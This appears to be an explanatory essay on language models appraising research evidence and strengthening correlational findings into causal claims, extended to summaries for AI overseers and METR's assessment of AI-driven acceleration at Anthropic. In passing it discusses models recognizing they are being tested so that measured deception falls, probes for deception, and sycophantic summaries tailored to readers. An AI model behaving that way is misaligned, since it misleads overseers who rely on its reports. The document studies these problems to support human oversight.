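The low agreement figures for RoB 2 are partly due to the tool itself. According to Nyrhi and colleagues, trained human reviewers who use it typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with one another. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, the panel and the original reviewers had a weighted kappa of 0.36, which is higher than o3's with either group but far from full agreement. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* also reports significant differences between Cochrane's ratings and those of three experienced reviewers. A model cannot agree closely with experts as a group when they differ this much from one another.

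Disagreement between o3 and the panel can still change which trials a review includes. Of the 50 trials, o3 rated 17 as high risk and the panel rated 11, but they agreed on only five. If a review excluded every high-risk trial, relying on o3 instead of the panel would remove 12 trials that the panel would have kept and keep six that the panel would have removed. The review could lose a sound trial of coffee that provided the best evidence for a causal claim.

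Models can be too lenient as well as too severe. On RoB 2, Gemini Flash 2.0 identified only 5% of the trials that experts rated high risk, while o3 identified 55%. In the cohort studies, GPT-4o found about half of the problems with how researchers selected participants, but it was 92% accurate in judging whether they had adjusted for confounders, compared with 77% for Moonshot and 82% for DeepSeek.

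The cohort results may overstate how well the models performed, because the three experts finalized their ratings after comparing them with the models' answers. They re-examined the papers where the ratings differed, but they could have shifted towards a model's answer without noticing.

A model can be consistent without being accurate. In Wang, Murad and Rajjo's test, Claude gave the same answer twice in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the question, but agreed with the human reviewers in only 14% to 69%. The researchers kept only the ratings on which two human teams agreed, so disagreement among experts is less likely to explain the low figures. They describe Gemini's accuracy as moderate to high on several questions, partly because of a coefficient that corrects for chance. For overall ratings, this coefficient was 0.67, although the raw agreement was 40%. An ordinary correction for chance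 can't raise agreement, so the coefficient probably counts near misses as partial agreement.

### Finding the evidence and judging it

A model can misjudge a study because it reasons badly or because it didn't find the relevant passage. Agai and Robinson separated these problems in *AI-Assisted Risk of Bias Assessment in Observational Studies* by giving a model the passages that human reviewers had used to assess 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals and health. The model's agreement with the reviewers was 95% to 100% on questions about what a paper explicitly reports, and 76% to 89% on questions that require judgment.

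These rates are much higher than those for ROBINS-I, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in finding the evidence. The ARGUS audit of economics papers also suggests this, since most of its harsh ratings followed a poor search of the paper. But the studies used different tools and models. Agai heads a company that sells review software, and the results come from a conference abstract with few details.

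Abstracts rarely contain enough information to appraise a study's methods. In a study published in April 2026, GPT-4o appraised the methods of trials in a sample of 800 articles. With the full text, its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.43, close to the 0.47 of a fine-tuned classifier. With only titles and abstracts, the GPT models scored 0.10 or less, barely better than guessing. A tool that reads only abstracts may therefore rate a study confidently without the information it needs.

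Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence behind medical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier trained on their internal activations had a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. However, the classifier relied largely on wording and did not transfer to other topics or grading systems.

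The test was close to impossible for any reader. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and the grade depended on how each trial's automated risk-of-bias score ranked within the database. A claim like "coffee reduced strokes" gives no clue whether its trial ranked near the top or the bottom. The result is a good reason not to ask a model to judge the strength of evidence from a claim alone, but it doesn't show that models ignore evidence they are given.

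Language models also have trouble judging several studies together. GRADE, the best-known system for this, rates the certainty of a whole body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5 classified the quality of evidence in systematic reviews correctly 39% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 32%. When the right answer was that there is no evidence, GPT-5 tended to give a confident, plausible reply instead. A review that relied on such a reply could report a finding on a question nobody has tested.

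### What Cochrane and its partners ask of reviewers

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which set standards for reviews, agreed on a common position on AI use in November 2025. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) call for human oversight, rigorous methods and full reporting of how reviewers used AI in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. Cochrane adds in its summary that reviewers must take responsibility and ensure that AI does not compromise the integrity of their work.

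The statement supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Cochrane's training slides list three RAISE papers, which cover recommended practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. The recommendations address software developers and organizations as well as reviewers, which matters because a review team can't easily test a commercial tool whose maker doesn't disclose its limitations. According to Flemyng (2025), the version of the statement in Cochrane's own database, many tools lack proper validation and their makers don't disclose their limitations.

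What counts as enough validation is harder to settle, and slides from the National Academies on RAISE list it as a question for discussion. Published evaluations are not always a safe guide either. The full title of *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) adds that this was "rarely with verifiable safeguards".

To protect the integrity of a review, a team cannot rely on a tool's general accuracy as evidence that its causal wording is correct. A tool may find every paper on coffee and stroke, extract every number correctly and still write that coffee prevents strokes. The team would need evidence on how often the tool presents a correlation as a causal effect.

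### Precautions for a review team

**Record the study design beside every claim.** The record should say who decided which people were exposed, when the researchers measured the exposure and the outcome, and what they adjusted for. "Observational" alone would encourage the crude rule that only trials can support causal claims. No one appears to have tested such records in a review, but there is some evidence for the idea. GPT-4.1 wrote far fewer causal summaries when the abstract came with a note on the study's design, although the note also warned that the study could not establish causality. For the invented coffee questionnaire, the record might look like this:

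| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "Coffee drinking was associated with fewer strokes" |
| Where it appears | Conclusion of the abstract |
| Kind of claim | Correlational |
| Who decided the exposure | The participants |
| Timing | Coffee and strokes measured at the same time |
| Adjusted for | Nothing |
| Main doubts | Healthy habits, people giving up coffee after a stroke, deaths before the survey |

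Extracting the original wording is a precaution that follows from the calculation of accumulated losses, but it has not been tested directly. A text search can confirm that each quotation appears in the paper, which catches invented quotations but not misleading selections. The abstract and the discussion may state the main claim with different strength, so the reviewer should extract it from both.

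An AI-assisted review should check each conclusion against the full text. The experiment with research agents directly supports combining full text with instructions to match claims to evidence. The check should look for findings that limit the conclusion as well as findings that support it, as SmoothScore does. It should also list specific changes to look for, including a change from association to cause, because checking models missed far fewer planted changes when they had a checklist. A person still has to read the flagged conclusions, since many flags will be false alarms if real overstatements are rare.

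**A person should stay involved in the appraisal.** *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* reports that language models alone appraised evidence worse than people did. Combining a person with a model was 91% to 95% accurate on AMSTAR, a tool for judging the methods of systematic reviews, but deferred 27% to 30% of the items. On a more complex tool, the combination deferred more than 70%, so it saved little work. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for rating trials that suggests an answer to each question and shows the supporting passages. Reviewers can correct both, and seeing them together makes it easier to tell whether the model misjudged the evidence or missed it.

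The review team should test the tool on a labelled sample of claims from the review's own topic. Two people should first label the claims independently, so that the team knows how much of the tool's error is ordinary disagreement between readers. The sample should include sound causal claims as well as unsound ones, to show whether the tool is too cautious.

The sample also has to be large enough. If the true rate is p and the acceptable margin of error is d, a 95% confidence interval needs roughly

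n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

labelled claims. For a tool that keeps the original strength 90% of the time, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 140 claims. With 50 claims, the margin is about 8 points. Even a perfect result on 60 claims is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%, and over three independent steps, errors at that rate would affect about one finding in seven.

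## What this means when AI summarizes evidence for human overseers

Regulators, company boards and funders decide whether to release, restrict or pay for AI systems, and few have time to read every technical report behind those decisions. If they ask a language model for a summary, they usually need a causal claim. Knowing that misuse fell after a developer added a safeguard is of little use to them unless the safeguard caused the drop.

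| Claim | Decision that depends on it | Another explanation for the same data | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The training change reduced deception" | Using the same change in the next model | The new model more often recognizes that it is in a test | Two copies of a model whose training differs only in that change |
| "The safeguard prevented misuse" | Releasing a more capable model | The misusers moved to another service or got better at hiding | Adding the safeguard for a random half of accounts first |
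| "AI use sped up research" | Restricting such research, or funding more of it | The company also bought more computing power | Assigning AI tools to researchers at random |

Suppose deceptive answers in a developer's tests fall from 8% to 3% after a training change. An AI summarizer might shorten "deceptive answers were less common after the change" to "the change reduced deception". If the model has only become better at recognizing tests, a board that relies on the shorter sentence may release a model that is as deceptive in use as the old one.

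### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

From August to October 2026, staff of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). They published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

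METR measured progress using AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

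This claim depends on the scores being comparable throughout the period, but not on any theory of what caused the change. METR cautions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, that the company's models are nearing the maximum on many benchmarks, and that tasks with clear answers may not represent messier work. The claim also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

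### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate. If the causes simply add up, AI contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the rate would be 1.18 times the old one, though nobody can observe this directly. The 80% also doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research, but a hurried summarizer could easily report it that way.

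Timing alone doesn't establish the cause. When Epoch AI, a research group, examined an earlier acceleration in AI capabilities, it found that developers had made several changes within the same few months, including using more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. METR could confidently rule out one other explanation, which was that the computing power used for training had grown faster. It also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

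Researchers also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this was a large part of the cause. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company would also give them about K times as much computing power for experiments. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, and AI's direct contribution is 55% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions gives 44% for AI and 36% for computing power. This assumes that extra computing power never gets more expensive, which is probably false.

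Both percentages could be right. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then the extra computing power is part of how AI contributed to progress. AI's total effect would be 80% and its direct effect 44%. A regulator who wants to know what would happen without AI assistance needs the total effect, while one who is considering a limit on research computing power needs to know how much of that effect comes through the experiments. Shortening "METR ruled out training compute" to "METR ruled out compute" in a summary would wrongly imply that METR had also ruled out the computing power used for experiments, which is what the dispute is about.

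### Evidence that could settle the attribution

Random assignment is the most direct way to support a causal claim. The pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. This supports a causal claim about two models and one task, but a company's progress depends on many tasks, and nobody in the study worked without AI.

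Extending results from individual researchers to a whole company requires several assumptions. METR (July 2026) considered what it would mean if Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, one standard economic model implies that each researcher's output would have risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

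*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reasons in the other direction. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Better software is only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace might require software to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure, about 12, but self-reports are weak evidence. In METR's May survey (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. The same month, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little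 evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

METR had better evidence than this, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI, so an overseer who doubts a summary of the 80% figure cannot resolve that doubt from the public report.

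### What happened to the hedges

Early accounts of the assessment differed in how firmly they presented METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, called the 80% figure tentative, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) kept the measured speed-up separate from its uncertain cause. Tadepalli wrote that METR "estimates" the share at 80%, which is firmer than a guess. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article based on Tadepalli's post and bylined Claude Sonnet 5.5, opens by saying without a hedge that METR credits 80% to AI. But Tadepalli's human-written post had already dropped much of the hedge, and one article can't show how often models drop hedges themselves.

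People can also understate findings. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

That small difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra, meeting it requires the company to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. It also requires a causal claim, that the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought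 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Summarizing this as "Anthropic has found that AI doubled its pace" would overstate what the company said.

### Overstated wording in interpretability papers

Overseers may want to use interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, to check whether a model is deceptive. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) audited the wording of 50 interpretability papers in February 2026. They rated each claim twice on Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual), once for what the method can establish and once for what the words suggest.

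A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its internal activity. A successful probe for deception, for example, shows that the activity and deception are correlated, which is first-level evidence. If the researchers write that the model "encodes" deception there, that claim is on the third level in the audit. Researchers also commonly change one group of components, see the behaviour change, and call the group "the circuit" for that behaviour, although other groups might produce it too.

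Readers could take the wording of 99 of the 185 claims (53.5%, 95% confidence interval 44% to 63%) as causally stronger than the method supports. For 23 claims, the gap between wording and method was two levels. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the wording.

The figure depends on the coding rules. Joshi and colleagues rated "may encode" as high as "encodes", although their notes record an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims. When they stopped counting 12 claims that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the figure fell to 47%. Language models did most of the labelling. Claude Opus 4.5 made the first set of ratings, and agreement among seven models on the size of the gap was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.56). People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and found that 84% needed no correction.

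Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were true or what the researchers meant. Specialists, for example, often use "encodes" as shorthand for "a probe can detect".

An overseer may not know that "encodes" is shorthand for a correlation, and a summarizer that copies the word will pass on the ambiguity. This may do no harm if the probe is only used to flag deception, because a correlation can be enough for detection. But it matters if the overseer concludes that developers could remove deception by deleting whatever the probe found.

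### Do people check what they read?

Much of the evidence on reliance comes from older kinds of automation. Okumura cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies in aviation, medicine and the military. It found that people often accept automated advice without checking it, especially when they are busy with other tasks. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, mainly of systems that advise doctors, also found that overreliance can lead people to follow wrong advice. Passi and Vorvoreanu reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2022 after reviewing about 60 studies. Okumura argues that language models make checking even harder because they explain themselves fluently on any subject, but did not test this claim on people.

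None of these reviews covers causal wording in AI summaries. In the closest experiment, most readers of social science abstracts still wrote causal summaries after a warning about the study's method. Adding feedback labelled as coming from an AI worked somewhat better. However, those readers could see the abstract, and someone who sees only a summary is less likely to notice a problem.

Summaries could link to their sources, but no one appears to have tested whether links help overseers notice when a summary has strengthened a causal claim. Links only help people who open them, and research on automation suggests that busy people often won't. Printing the original words beside the claim would probably work better, because an overseer could see "perhaps about 80%" next to "AI caused the acceleration" without looking anything up.

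Okumura suggests having one model draft advice and a second audit its causal claims. This is plausible because the models became cautious again when asked, but Okumura tested neither separate models nor human readers. A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Joshi and colleagues raise this concern about their own seven labelling models, which had probably all learned from the same interpretability literature. If the summarizer and the auditor both take "encodes" at face value, the auditor's approval is no further evidence that the claim is sound.

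### Mistakes and flattery

A summary can overstate the evidence because the model misread the source or dropped a hedge, or because it tailored the summary to what the reader seemed to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Unlike a plain mistake, sycophancy should produce summaries that change with the reader.

There is good evidence that models overstate findings even when they have no sign of what the reader wants. GPT-4.1 wrote causal summaries of most abstracts that reported only associations, and research agents overstated their sources when answering neutral questions. On sycophancy in general, Okumura cites Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that models tend to agree with users and that training on people's ratings may reward this.

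Evidence that models strengthen causal claims to please a reader is weaker. Okumura interprets the models' lack of caution in practical advice this way, but the experiment compared two kinds of request and did not vary the answer the reader hoped for. The 2024 headline experiment is more direct, since models wrote more causal headlines when the prompt wrongly called a finding causal. But the models may have relied on the prompt's false description rather than tried to please the reader.

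The METR assessment would be a good text for testing whether a model flatters its readers. Researchers could have the model summarize it many times and vary only the reader, who might be a regulator in favour of a pause, an investor hoping for growth or someone with no stated view. If the model stated the 80% more firmly for the first two, that would be evidence of flattery. If it dropped the hedge equally often for all three, flattery would not be the cause. The distinction matters because an agency can measure and correct for a constant error, but a flattering summarizer would give each side in a dispute stronger support for what it already believed.

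### When a summary is better than none

The best argument for AI summaries is that most overseers would otherwise read only a headline or a press release, or nothing. A model can read 50 papers in the time a person needs for one, and can compare a company's public statements with an outside review of them. Recent models also make far fewer unhedged causal claims when asked to be cautious, while a press officer promoting a product may be less willing to hedge.

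The main worry is that without such instructions, most errors overstate the evidence, and overseers act on the strongest claims. Suppose a funder asks for summaries of reports on 20 safeguards. Four reports describe randomized tests in which the safeguard worked, and 16 describe only correlations. If the model presents a quarter of the correlations as effects, the funder will see eight safeguards that "prevent misuse", four of them because of the model's errors. The error rate is 20% over all the reports, but 50% among the safeguards the funder is likely to pay for.

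The funder could read the original passages for those eight, which would expose all four errors and take much less work than reading all 20 reports. This check works only if the originals are available, and much of METR's evidence is not. It would also miss any effective safeguard whose results the model had understated, which is more likely if the funder had asked for caution. Reading a few of the 12 rejected reports as well would give some idea of how often that happens.
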